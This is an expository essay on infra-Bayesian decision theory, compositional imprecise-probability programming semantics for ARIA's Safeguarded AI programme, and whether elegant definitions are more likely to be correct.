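If Nirvana is worth infinitely much, any positive chance of disproving the prediction is enough. If it has a finite value, the chance has to be in proportion to the harm. Let D be the total variation distance between what happens under the wrong prediction and what would have happened under the right one, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Let x be the highest real utility divided by the value of Nirvana, with the lowest utility set at 0. When hypotheses are sets of ordinary distributions,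 Appel's condition is

probability of disproving the prediction ≥ x × D,

for every pair of predicted and actual policies. (If a policy allows several distributions, D is the distance to the nearest.)

When the driver mistakes a payer for a refuser, the probability on the left is 0.01. The two distributions share only a 0.01 chance of death, so D is 0.99 and x can be at most 1/99. If utilities range up to 1, a Nirvana worth 99 is enough whatever the utilities of the outcomes. A Nirvana worth 100 meets this bound, while one worth 1 is far below it.

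The next table applies the condition to standard problems. It gives the chance of disproving the misprediction that would hurt an agent following the best policy.

| Problem | Chance of disproving it | Does the problem survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | certain | yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | 1/2, when the coin lands heads | yes |
| The termite letter, also called XOR blackmail, with a 1% chance of termites | 99% | yes |
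| Both boxes transparent; B is empty only if the predictor expects the agent to take both on seeing it empty | certain | yes |
| Both boxes transparent; B is full only if she expects the agent to take just B on seeing it full | zero | no |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, 99% accuracy | 1% | only if Nirvana is worth enough |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, perfect accuracy | zero | no |

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* adds the version of Death in Damascus with a coin for sale to the problems that survive, and explains how the two groups differ. A perfect predictor causes no difficulty if the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. For example, if the agent refuses blackmail, a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment will send the threat and receive a refusal. The difficulty arises when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible.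 A wrong prediction then keeps the agent out of that situation, so it never gets to show that it would have made the sacrifice.

When both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor fills B only for agents who would leave the $1,000 behind, the causal form therefore doesn't distinguish the right policy from a wrong one. Murphy picks the prediction that the agent would take both boxes, so B is empty and the agent never sees it full. The most the agent can guarantee is $1,000, by taking both boxes when B is empty. Its choice when B is full doesn't affect this worst case, so leaving the $1,000 behind and taking both boxes are tied, even though that choice determines whether it gets the million in the original problem.

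*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that repetition can make a slightly noisy version work. Suppose the predictor fills B 1 per cent of the time even when she expects the agent to take both boxes. In one round, a mispredicted agent has a 1 per cent chance to contradict her. The chance that it never can falls to about 37 per cent after 100 rounds and below 1 per cent after 500. Over enough rounds, Murphy does better by letting the predictor be right, and leaving the $1,000 behind becomes the best policy. Repetition does not help in the hitchhiker problem if the agent dies in the first round.

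### Why Nirvana came to be worth 1

The original construction gave Nirvana infinite value. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* justifies this choice by saying that it covers more problems and reproduces updateless decision theory in full. It even handles perfect predictors, because it records which zero-probability events are still possible, so Murphy avoids any environment with an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana. The same post says a finite value would be cleaner mathematically and fit better with the theory of learning. With infinite value, the post's definitions had to exclude negative masses on Nirvana, strip Nirvana out before averaging hypotheses, and discard some points during updates.

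Appel later found that the value of Nirvana follows from which utilities the theory allows. If it allows any bounded utility, two contradictory certainties have no point in common, so a contradiction has infinite value, because the lowest value over an empty set is infinite by convention. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, upper completion gives all such certainties a shared point with no mass and b = 1, so a contradiction is worth exactly 1. Nirvana had looked like a hack, but the theory already implied it through how it values contradictions. This argument from elegance supports either value, depending on the range of utilities.

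He argues for the finite value on behavioural grounds, since treating contradictions as good gives an agent a reason to do whatever it expects not to do. Suppose going right is worth 0.5 and going left 0.4, and the agent's only distribution gives a 99.9 per cent chance that it goes left and a 0.1 per cent chance that a cosmic ray damages it and sends it right, which is worth 0. With Nirvana worth 1, left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006, and right is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999. The agent goes right, which happens to be correct, but the same reasoning could lead it to a disastrous act because that act was improbable. Appel's remedy is to leave the agent's own choice open, with one distribution for each intention and a 0.1 per cent chance of a cosmic ray in both. Left is then worth 0.4006 and right 0.5005, so the agent goes right for sensible reasons.

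Even an agent with many hypotheses may have some that determine its choice. Suppose one hypothesis, with a weight of 10 per cent, implies that the agent never presses a button. Under the other hypotheses it might press it, and pressing is worth 0. Not pressing is worth 0.5 under every hypothesis. If N is the value assigned to pressing under the first hypothesis, the expected value of pressing is 0.1 × N + 0.9 × 0. With N = 1, this is 0.1, which is less than 0.5, so the agent doesn't press the button. With infinite N, the agent presses it because the one unlikely hypothesis outweighs all the others.

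Large finite values of N have the same problem. In this example, N has to be below 5 to keep the agent from pressing the button, but at least 39.6 for the hitchhiker to assign the correct value to paying. If the driver is 99.9 per cent accurate, N has to be almost 400. No single value gives the intended behaviour in both cases, so whoever chooses N has to decide which kind of mistake matters more, or make sure that no hypothesis in the prior predicts the agent's own choices.

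A low value of N seems the better default for an agent that has to learn, since its prior will probably contain some bad hypotheses about itself, and repeated encounters can make up for a small chance of disproving a prediction. Even then, Nirvana may come too late to matter if the agent discounts future rewards. The acausal form is still the better statement of what the agent should do, because it needs no Nirvana and also gives the right answer for perfect predictors. For problems that meet the fairness condition, one can use the causal form and still get the right answer. The problem of a hitchhiker facing a driver who predicts perfectly doesn't meet that condition at any value of N, so making the hitchhiker pay requires the acausal form, for which practical algorithms are less likely.

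## Programming semantics: combining chance with unknown odds

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses combine chance, where the probabilities are known, with Knightian uncertainty, where there are no probabilities. Programming languages for modelling uncertain systems also combine the two. Computer scientists have found that a few rules for rewriting programs in these languages each seem harmless but together imply that two programs that should differ have the same meaning. A language designer therefore has to give up a rule or change how people write the programs.

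### Why a modelling language needs a semantics

A semantics for a programming language is a rule that gives every program a mathematical meaning. Programs with the same meaning can replace each other inside any larger program, so choosing a semantics means choosing which programs count as equivalent. Suppose "toss" returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the meaning of a program is the distribution of its results. Then "toss + toss" can return 0, 1 or 2, while "2 × toss" can return only 0 or 2, so the two aren't equivalent, even though x + x equals 2x in school algebra.

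The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme that depends on this choice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's theorists are to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. A world model describes how a system and its surroundings behave. A specification sets out what behaviour is acceptable, for instance by capping the probability of an accident. The controller operates the system, and the proof certificate shows that the controller meets the specification in the world model. The proof is useful only if everyone agrees on what the model and the specification mean.

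ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), on a workshop held that March, says that all the other parts of the programme depend in some way on this language. One group at the workshop said the most critical feature to model was imprecise probabilities of reaching a given state. Participants already had a promising way to combine chance with Knightian uncertainty by naming the unknowns. They didn't yet know how to implement the names, which programs to treat as the same, or whether the approach would help in practice.

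Sam Staton gave a talk on the subject there. Liell-Cock and Staton (2025) worked out the theory in *Compositional Imprecise Probability*. They thank Kosoy and Appel, among others, for discussions at ARIA's workshops.

### Two programs that should differ

The language is deliberately small. A program can store a result in a variable, use an if-statement, toss a fair coin, or make a Knightian draw. A Knightian draw takes one ball from a new urn of balls marked "true" and "false", in unknown number and proportion. Each urn is used for only one draw, so nobody can estimate its contents by drawing repeatedly.

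Both of the following programs return red, green or blue. The one-draw program makes a Knightian draw x and tosses a coin. The two-draw program makes Knightian draws x and y and tosses a coin.

| Coin | One-draw program | Two-draw program |
|---|---|---|
| heads | red if x is true, otherwise green | red if x is true, otherwise green |
| tails | red if x is true, otherwise blue | red if y is true, otherwise blue |

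The one-draw program gives red if x is true, and green or blue with probability 1/2 each if x is false. The odds of x are unknown, so the program should describe every mixture of these two distributions. In the triangle of all distributions over the three colours, these mixtures form a line segment along which green and blue are equally likely.

The two-draw program should describe a larger region with four corners. Two are the ends of that segment. The other two are half red and half blue (x true, y false), and half red and half green (x false, y true).

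### Three demands and a derivation

Liell-Cock and Staton want to be able to rewrite programs in three ways.

- **Reordering:** if neither of two steps uses the other's result, their order makes no difference.
- **Dropping:** one can delete a step whose result nothing uses.
- **Hoisting:** if both branches of an if-statement begin with the same step, one can perform it once, before the if-statement.

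The first two let people draw a program as boxes joined by wires, without recording an order for boxes that aren't connected. Requiring reordering is reasonable in this language because its programs can't overwrite stored data; it would be too strict for programs that do. In ordinary probability theory, reordering amounts to Fubini's theorem, which allows averaging over two variables in either order. Hoisting follows from the standard rules for if-statements.

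Together, the three demands turn the one-draw program into the two-draw program, though each looks mild. The derivation starts with the draw of x, followed by the toss and the choice of colour.

1. Toss the coin before drawing x (reordering).
2. Move the draw into the if-statement, so that each branch begins by drawing x (hoisting in reverse).
3. In the tails branch, call the result y instead of x. Only that branch uses it, so the label is arbitrary.
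4. Add an unused draw of y to the heads branch and an unused draw of x to the tails branch (dropping in reverse).
5. Both branches now begin by drawing x and y, so make both draws once, before the if-statement (hoisting).
6. Toss the coin after the draws instead of before them (reordering).

Any semantics that meets the three demands must therefore give both programs the same meaning, so it can't assign the segment to one and the four-cornered region to the other. From step 2 on, each branch contains a draw, and a reader can't tell whether the branches share an urn or have separate ones.

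### What the convex-powerset model gives up

In the standard model, which computer scientists call the convex-powerset model, the meaning of a program is a credal set. The set for a coin toss has one member, and the set for a Knightian draw contains all distributions over "true" and "false". To run a second step after a first, the model takes each corner of the first step's set, picks a distribution for the second step after each possible result, and averages those distributions. It does this for every combination of picks, then adds all mixtures of these averages.

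If the one-draw program draws first, this calculation gives the segment, because only the coin toss is left once x is settled. But if the program tosses first, the draw allows anything between red and green after heads, and anything between red and blue after tails. Red after heads can be combined with blue after tails, which averages to half red and half blue. Taking all the combinations gives the four-cornered region.

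The model therefore fails at step 1 of the derivation, though it satisfies dropping and hoisting. It effectively lets the contents of the urn depend on how the coin landed, much as Kosoy and Appel let Murphy choose after an earlier result is known. The failure is easy to miss, and Liell-Cock and Staton note that their derivation apparently contradicts a lemma in a 2008 paper by Bart Jacobs.

The effect is even worse if we also require that swapping the marks "true" and "false" makes no difference. This requirement is plausible because nothing is known about the urn, and swapping heads and tails likewise makes no difference for a fair coin. K(t, u) denotes the program that makes a Knightian draw and runs t on "true" and u on "false", and C(t, u) denotes the same program with a fair coin.

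| Program | Why it equals the one above |
|---|---|
| K(t, u) | |
| C(K(t, u), K(t, u)) | it adds a toss that changes nothing |
| C(K(t, u), K(u, t)) | it exchanges the marks in one urn |
| K(C(t, u), C(u, t)) | it draws before tossing |
| K(C(t, u), C(t, u)) | it exchanges heads and tails |
| C(t, u) | it drops a draw that changes nothing |

The Knightian draw is now equivalent to a fair coin toss, so someone who knows nothing about an urn would have to treat it as fifty-fifty, which people use credal sets to avoid. Earlier models avoid this by giving up some of the equations, though they differ in which ones. In all three models that Liell-Cock and Staton compare, a draw and a toss can't swap order. In the model based on random collections of results, unused draws can't be dropped either, and in the one called indexed valuations, unused tosses can't be dropped. The convex-powerset model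 gives up only the reordering.

### Naming the draws

Liell-Cock and Staton keep all three demands and change the language instead. Every Knightian draw is labelled with the name of its urn, and draws with the same name have the same result. The one-draw program uses only the name a₁, while the two-draw program uses a₁ for x and a₂ for y. The meaning of a program is now a table instead of a credal set, with a distribution for each possible combination of results from the named draws.

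| a₁ | a₂ | One-draw program | Two-draw program |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | red | red |
| true | false | red | half red, half blue |
| false | true | half green, half blue | half red, half green |
| false | false | half green, half blue | half green, half blue |

Mixing the rows in every possible way recovers the credal set, which is the segment for the one-draw program and the four-cornered region for the other.

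All three demands hold because each row of the table fixes the result of every draw. This leaves an ordinary program with coin tosses, and ordinary probability already satisfies the demands. The derivation now fails because both branches draw from a₁ after step 2. Step 3 can rename the variable in the tails branch, but it can't replace the urn, so a₂ never appears. Naming the urns also prevents the collapse into a fair coin. Exchanging the marks in an urn exchanges rows of the table, so one has to record the exchange and can't make it in one branch while ignoring it in the other.

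Two people who write programs separately may both pick the name a₁ for unrelated urns. Liell-Cock and Staton solve this problem with a graded monad. A monad is a standard way to chain computations that do more than return a value, such as making random choices. It specifies how to treat a plain value as a trivial computation and how to pass the result of one computation to the next. In a graded monad, each computation also has a label, called its grade, and chaining two computations combines their grades.

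The grade records which names a computation uses. A plain value or a coin toss uses none. If a computation that uses a₁ feeds into one that uses a₂, the result uses both. If both computations use a₁, the graded monad treats the two uses as different urns, so one of them needs a new name. The two branches of an if-statement can share a name, as they do in the one-draw program once the draw has moved inside.

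The grades are partly a choice of presentation. *Deriving Program Logics from Distributive Monoidal Categories* (2025) uses this model to illustrate the general fact that one can replace grades with an extra variable for each grade. A programmer could then treat the urns' results as ordinary inputs, but would have to pass them around explicitly.

### Tighter bounds

There are two ways to get a credal set for a two-step program. One is to chain the steps with their names and drop the names at the end. The other is to drop the names first and then chain the resulting credal sets by the convex-powerset rule. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the first set is always contained in the second.

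For the one-draw program with the coin tossed first, the named calculation gives the segment and the convex-powerset calculation gives the four-cornered region. Suppose green scores 10, blue −10 and red 0. Green and blue are equally likely at every point on the segment, so the expected score is always 0. Over the larger region, it ranges from −5 to 5.

The tighter answer is right only if the urn's contents don't depend on the toss. If an opponent watches the coin and then fills the urn, the wider answer is correct. The named language can also describe this case by using a separate urn for each result the opponent might see, and the proof of the theorem uses that construction to recover the wider set. The table can get large, since ten possible results with a draw after each require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. But the convex-powerset model can't recover the tighter answer, because discarding the names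 also discards the information about which draws shared an urn.

### Could a simpler semantics do the same job?

Tables contain more detail than credal sets, and some of it looks redundant. Let F be the program that draws from a and returns red on "true" and green on "false", and let G do the opposite. Both have the same credal set, which contains every mixture of red and green. One could therefore merge F and G, as Kosoy and Appel merged sets that behave alike.

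The second theorem rules this out. We can see why by putting each program inside a larger one that tosses a coin, runs F or G on heads, and on tails reports what came out of urn a.

| Draw from a | Larger program with F | Larger program with G |
|---|---|---|
| true | half red, half "true" | half green, half "true" |
| false | half green, half "false" | half red, half "false" |

These two larger programs have different credal sets, since only the first can give half red and half "true". If F and G had the same meaning, one could replace the other here, and programs with different credal sets would count as equal. The same construction works for any two programs whose tables differ. The tails branch marks each row so that no two rows can merge, and doubling the probabilities from the heads branch gives back the original table. Liell-Cock and Staton conclude that their theory is maximal, meaning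 that adding any further equation would equate different credal sets or break the rules for combining programs.

Every distinction the semantics draws affects the credal set of some larger program, which is a good argument for keeping the names. Kosoy and Appel's theorem about completed sets has the same form, with worst-case values in place of larger programs.

The theorem compares the theory only with versions of itself that merge more programs and use the same grades. A theory built in some other way could also be maximal, so the theorem doesn't make the semantics canonical in the sense of being the only reasonable one. Liell-Cock and Staton also leave open how far their results depend on their choice of grades.

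The result also depends on which properties one demands. Two programs that expect an input could count as the same if, for every input, some relabelling of the draws makes them match. This rule leads back to the convex-powerset model and loses reordering. Alternatively, one could require a single relabelling that works for every input, but this loses hoisting. Both rules yield credal sets for finished programs, which need no input, so they differ only on the parts from which people build those programs.

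Liell-Cock and Staton think the single-relabelling rule could be useful in a language with no general if-statement. They also accept that their demands may matter less in program refinement, where a programmer leaves a choice open on purpose and fills it in later. Maximality is therefore a reason to choose this semantics only for people who already want all three demands met.

### From theory to working code

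In August 2026, Liell-Cock and Staton partly answered the workshop's question about practice by publishing Imp, a library of about 1,200 lines for the programming language Haskell. A program's type, a description that Haskell checks before the program runs, includes the names the program uses. Haskell rejects a program if two consecutive steps use the same name, because the programmer could mean either to reuse one result or to draw again with the same unknown odds.

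The main example is a robot trying to get from P0 to P2 through P1. Each move succeeds with a probability between 60 and 90 per cent. The two moves have separate names because their odds may differ. The table shows where the robot may be after two moves in the extreme cases.

| Chance that each move succeeds | Reaches P2 | Stops at P1 | Still at P0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for both | 36% | 48% | 16% |
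| 60% for one, 90% for the other | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| 90% for both | 81% | 18% | 1% |

It makes no difference which move has the better odds, so the credal set is a triangle. The robot's chance of reaching P2 lies between 36 and 81 per cent, so a specification requiring at least a one-in-three chance would hold whatever the true odds are.

Sometimes unknown odds don't affect the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host has two doors to choose from, and in the textbook version he picks each with equal probability. An Imp program can treat his choice as a Knightian draw instead, and the chance of winning by switching is still exactly 2/3.

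Exact answers can be slow to compute, because k names can require 2ᵏ separate calculations. The program for a second, more realistic robot, which can also move backwards, requires 16 calculations instead of 4. Liell-Cock and Staton offer faster methods, but the fastest treats repeated uses of a name as if they were unrelated. This loses the precision that names provide, so for the one-draw program it returns the range from −5 to 5 instead of 0. The true range still always lies within the bounds it returns.

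noDice, a 2026 extension of the probabilistic language Dice, has a command for unknown choices but does not name them. Liell-Cock and Staton credit it with state-of-the-art algorithms for calculating answers, but object that common ways of rewriting programs, such as reordering, are no longer valid. People who mainly want numbers from finished programs may find this limitation acceptable.

In *String Diagrams for Graded Monoidal Theories, with an Application to Imprecise Probability*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) gave diagrammatic axioms for a variant of the named model. Boxes stand for steps, and wires stand for the values that pass between them, with additional wires for the grades. The diagrams also cover conditioning, which restricts a program to the runs that fit an observation. Axioms of this kind let one show that two programs are equivalent by redrawing one as the other, without calculating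 their tables.

### One way to combine beliefs, or several?

A semantics for combining programs also determines how to combine beliefs about two separate things. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Lynch (2024) found several ways to do this, which he called somewhat canonical, and he considered more than one useful. One assumes that the two things are independent, another allows any connection between them, and others are asymmetric.

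The difference shows up even with two coins known to be fair. If they are independent, the probability that both land heads is 1/4. If nothing is known about how they might be linked, that probability could be anywhere from 0 (they always land differently) to 1/2 (they always match).

Tosses in Liell-Cock and Staton's language are independent, so a program that tosses two coins gives two heads with probability 1/4. A program can also link the coins by tossing the first and then making a Knightian draw to decide whether the second matches it. Each coin is still fair, but the probability of two heads ranges from 0 to 1/2. Liell-Cock and Staton show that every credal set with finitely many corners comes from some table. Lynch's examples are therefore no objection to using one language, provided that its users state which connections they assume. He welcomed the names for a similar reason, arguing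 that people working out what they believe should write down all their unknowns anyway.

The language so far has no loops, so a program can't make an unlimited number of draws, and Liell-Cock and Staton restrict the theory to finitely many outcomes. Models of power grids or medical devices would need to go beyond both limits.

### Has Safeguarded AI chosen a semantics?

In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still described the intended output of the theory work as "a single artefact that is a dissertation-length definition" of the languages. It listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them active, including Staton's. Kosoy's and Zanasi's were among the seven marked as closed. The list doesn't include reasons for the closures, and some of those projects may have finished.

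The Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to fund many teams and then combine their formalisms. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), one team expected to embed either other teams' formalisms in its own or its own in theirs, and gave imprecise probability as an example. In November 2025 the mathematician John Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, on his blog Azimuth, that the programme had detached all but a few teams from the main project and left them free to pursue their own ideas. Baez was an outside observer and apologised in advance for any errors.

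By his account, the remaining work consisted of software for programming with category theory, some example applications, and a framework called the double operadic theory of systems. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, present the framework as a general theory of how to build systems by connecting smaller ones. Their two detailed examples are Petri nets, which model the flow of items through a process, and deterministic machines. Neither requires deciding how to combine chance with Knightian uncertainty. Baez expected Myers, Libkind and others to write a 300-page account of the whole setup by September 2026.

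Meanwhile, the programme's aims had grown. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped a planned machine-learning project because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities. ARIA decided instead to broaden the mathematical toolkit to cover areas such as software and hardware verification. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She argues that committing to any single existing modelling language "would prematurely cap the scope of potential applications", and that theorists should look for a common substrate for expressing and combining many such languages. The substrate should be able to accommodate both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. She still wants a reference definition with a formal semantics. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

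Two shared tools have appeared at other levels, though neither settles which semantics to use. In September 2026 a post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook, which holds the programme's working documents, presented an extended kind of Petri net as "A Common Language for Complex Systems", with a supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory as examples. *Introducing GAIOS*, from the research lab Ink & Switch, describes a platform the lab is building where the teams can connect their modelling tools.

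A substrate that hosts many languages can postpone that decision but can't avoid it. Suppose one team's language allows draws and tosses to swap order and another's doesn't. Translating the one-draw program from the first language to the second could change its expected score from exactly 0 to a range from −5 to 5, and a proof that relied on the exact value would no longer be valid.

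## Whether an elegant definition is more likely to be right

Some of these researchers treated elegance as a sign that a definition was right. Appel called two topologies "objectively correct" because continuity alone led to them. Soares took the neatness of alt-complexity as evidence for it, though he later doubted that it explained as much as he had thought. Such judgements are hard to test in alignment theory because nobody yet knows which definitions will last. But logicians faced a similar choice in the 1930s, when they wanted an exact definition of what one can calculate, and we know the outcome.

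### Computability in the 1930s

The vague concept was an effective method, a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper can follow, without insight or ingenuity, to reach a result in finitely many steps. Long multiplication is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes several exact replacements, including these three.

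| Definition | Main contributors | A function on the positive integers is calculable if |
|---|---|---|
| λ-definability | Alonzo Church, Stephen Kleene | repeated substitution in a special notation produces its values |
| Recursiveness | many people, above all Kurt Gödel | its values follow from a finite set of equations |
| Turing computability | Alan Turing | a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape can produce its values |

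Church and Kleene proved that λ-definability and general recursiveness pick out the same functions, and Turing proved that his own definition matches them. Church argued that the agreement of two such different definitions made it more likely that they had captured the intended concept. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, later named this the argument by confluence. The argument doesn't seem to have convinced Gödel. In a letter of November 1935, Church reported that Gödel regarded the proposal to use λ-definability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel apparently accepted Church's claim only after he saw Turing's analysis, even though the definition of general recursiveness was largely his own.

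Equivalent definitions can all share the same error, as the logician Georg Kreisel pointed out. For example, the primitive recursive functions are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. In the 1920s, these might have seemed to include every calculable function. They have several equivalent definitions, one using equations and another using loops, but all of them leave out a function that Wilhelm Ackermann described in 1928 and that a person can calculate by rote.

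Turing argued that a person doing a calculation can recognise only finitely many symbols, take in at most some number B of squares of paper at once, and shift attention by at most some number L of squares. The person alters one symbol at a time and has finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing then described a machine with the same limits and argued that a simpler machine, which reads one square and moves one square at a time, can imitate it. For example, if B is 3 and L is 5, the simpler machine reads three squares in turn and makes up to five single moves. So if Turing's list of limits is right, his machines can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote.

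The equivalence proofs show that the class of functions doesn't depend on the notation. Gödel thought this very important, because the definitions of "provable" and "definable" then available did depend on the language used. Turing's analysis gives a reason to believe that this class is the one people had in mind, but one can dispute its premises. Gandy thought that Turing had argued too briefly that a one-dimensional tape can replace a two-dimensional page, and Gödel himself later objected that the mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might not stay finite.

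Elegance did little to settle how to define computability. Church's notation is at least as concise as Turing's tape, but Church acknowledged that Turing's definition made the connection with the ordinary concept immediately evident. Turing's definition was easier to interpret because each part of the machine corresponds to something a person does when computing by hand.

Several logicians have since proved versions of the claim from axioms, but a sceptic can still ask whether the axioms describe calculation correctly. Emil Post raised a related worry in 1936, when he criticised Church for presenting a working hypothesis as a definition, which he said "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

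### Fruitful definitions in mathematics

The later uses of a definition can also be a reason to trust it. Tappenden uses this idea to answer the charge that mathematicians' preferences are only a matter of convenience. He grants that a tidy statement alone proves little, since one could "unify" the study of milkshakes and Saturn by inventing a word for anything that is one or the other. But he denies that one can recognise an artificial concept from the form of its definition. The Legendre symbol is defined by separate cases, yet for any two whole numbers and any odd prime, the symbol of their product is the product of their symbols. For example, the square numbers leave remainders of 1, 2 and 4 on division by 7 (ignoring multiples of 7), so (2/7) = 1 and (3/7) = −1. Multiplying these gives −1, which is the correct value of (6/7). Mathematicians have learned from experience that functions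 with such properties tend to be worth studying.

Tappenden adds that natural concepts support correct predictions. Leonhard Euler, for instance, conjectured the law of quadratic reciprocity from examples, decades before Gauss proved it. Artificial concepts usually don't support correct predictions. The standard example is "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is first observed before a certain date and is green, or if it is first observed later and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is grue, but it would be a mistake to predict that emeralds first examined later will be grue too.

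This is a good argument for trusting definitions that have explained facts nobody used to construct them, but it gives much weaker support to a new definition that merely looks elegant. By Tappenden's reckoning, nearly 200 years passed between Euler's work and the general theory that vindicated the Legendre symbol, while most definitions in alignment theory are less than twenty years old. Historians of mathematics also rarely record the elegant definitions that led nowhere.

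### Definitions that survive optimisation

Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, argues that alignment needs definitions that keep working when something optimises hard for them. In his example, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded weight instead, it produced heavy lumps. Both measures were reasonable until the factory optimised for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

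Wentworth thinks that some definitions escape this problem. Suppose engineers want to make sure that a device's radio emissions don't reveal its internal signals. They could require the two to have zero correlation, or they could require zero mutual information, where the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))], over all pairs of values.

Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the emission Y is X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, because the averages of X and of X × Y are both 0. But anyone who detects Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. If the mutual information were zero, X and Y would be independent, and no analysis of the emission could reveal anything about X.

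The two requirements are equivalent for signals that jointly follow a normal distribution, so engineers who tested only such signals would find no difference. An adversary would look for signals where the requirements differ. Optimisation therefore takes people outside the domain where the definitions agree, as larger number systems did with the definition of "prime".

Wentworth calls a definition that survives this a "True Name". He expects True Names to turn up in many different instances of a concept. He says the real test is to show, by proof and by experiment, that systems meeting the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. This test is a demanding version of fit to intended behaviour, and it doesn't favour elegance as such, since correlation is the easier of the two measures to calculate.

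He acknowledges that people have sometimes succeeded without a True Name. Competition and reputation gave us good nails before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and that a badly aligned AI system could look fine until it was too late to try again.

Critics on the forum doubted that one example from information theory shows we can find equally robust definitions for alignment, and one noted that engineers normally work with tolerances. Even a good definition protects only against what it covers, so zero mutual information between the radio emission and the internal signals doesn't rule out a leak through heat. Wentworth's example shows that robust definitions exist, but it is still unknown whether "goal" or "human values" has one.

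### When formalising does harm

Richard Ngo has described two attitudes to formality. One is to develop a formal system that is currently less useful than informal understanding, because it may eventually become more useful. The other is to assume that formalising an idea has already improved it, and to start arguing in the formal terms. Ngo has no objection to the first attitude but thinks the second can do harm. His example is behaviourism, which was more formal than intuitive psychology and, in his view, less correct, though it later contributed to research on learning by trial and error. He also considers utility theory a useful supplement, but misleading as the main way to think about the risks from AI.

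The person Ngo was debating replied that anyone who thought "goals" a better concept than "utility functions" should try to formalise goals. Ngo answered that doing so seems to produce utility functions, and that a researcher can study them while still thinking in terms of goals. Others defend formalisation as a check on understanding, because trying to write an idea as a program can reveal that one doesn't understand it well enough. Ngo could accept this, since formalisation can be a useful check without producing a concept ready to replace the old one.

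Shimi (2021), in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, warns about formalising too early, using his own mistakes as examples. While trying to clarify what it means for a system to be directed at a goal, he proposed a mathematical definition without checking carefully enough that it fit the idea. He also wrote a whole post arguing that he didn't need to look at applications, and later decided that he had been wrong. A researcher in this position can prove correct theorems about a definition and learn little about the original question. When elegance and accuracy conflict, Shimi recommends accuracy. He also recommends several ways to avoid the trap:

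- collect clear examples and counterexamples before writing any mathematics
- imagine that the definition has failed, and look for the reason
- build several simple models that contradict one another
- formalise the concept for one application at a time, and unify the results later.

Wentworth, who made the last suggestion, added in the comments that it works only with several applications, usually at least three, which should be as different from one another as possible. He compared this to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from different places. Using varied applications can also provide the independent agreement that Garrabrant's eight definitions lacked.

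Delaying formalization also has a drawback, because ideas that stay informal are hard to refute. Shimi says his advice would be bad for researchers from philosophy and most of the social sciences, who may need to build more models. Garrabrant, according to Shimi, keeps an idea vague until its parts fit together and only then writes down the formal version, which is a compromise between formalizing early and staying informal.

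### Same behaviour, different structure

Even a correct proof of equivalence may cover the wrong property. *Behavior versus structure*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, defines an AI system's behaviour as its actions as a function of its observations, and its structure as the mechanism that produces them. As functions on numbers, x + x and 2x are identical, but one procedure adds and the other multiplies. Quicksort and bubble sort put any list in the same order, but for 1,000 items in random order, quicksort typically makes about 11,000 comparisons, while the simplest version of bubble sort makes 499,500. The equivalence proofs of the 1930s were also about behaviour, since they showed that the definitions pick out the same functions, but not how many steps each method needs.

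The Dovetail page discusses the danger of AI systems, which people can observe in only some situations. A system's structure determines what it will do in the rest. Suppose one program doubles its input, and another looks up the answer in a table that stops at 100 and returns 0 for anything larger. Tests with inputs up to 100 can't distinguish them. A definition of "agent" based only on observed behaviour could group together systems that act very differently in new situations.

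Two systems that behave identically for every possible input cannot differ in new situations, so the objection applies mainly to equivalences that people have checked on a limited set of inputs. Even when equivalence is proved for every input, structure can still matter, because it affects how fast a system runs and what happens when someone retrains or damages it. The page also claims that agent-like structure, unlike agent-like behaviour, implies that the behaviour will generalise. To test that claim, researchers would need a precise definition of agent-like structure, which raises the original problem again.

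### A formalism for each context

These arguments all assume that a community needs one official definition, or at most a few. In 2024 the researcher Sahil questioned this assumption with a proposal called live theory. A theory usually becomes general by including variables that people fill in for each case. Sahil wants theories that can adapt in ways no list of variables allows. The project's supporters compare an ordinary theory to an email template with a blank for the recipient's name, and a live theory to a set of instructions from which an AI writes a different email to each person. Researchers might then share an informal account of a concept such as deception and have an AI write a suitable formal definition for each problem. If this worked, choosing a canonical definition would matter much less.

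Sahil stresses that this differs from autoformalisation, the automatic translation of existing mathematics into a form a computer can check. The sympathetic introduction *scaling what used not to scale* concedes that live theory "barely" exists so far. It also expects systematic theories to remain important, because they are good tools for building complex thoughts.

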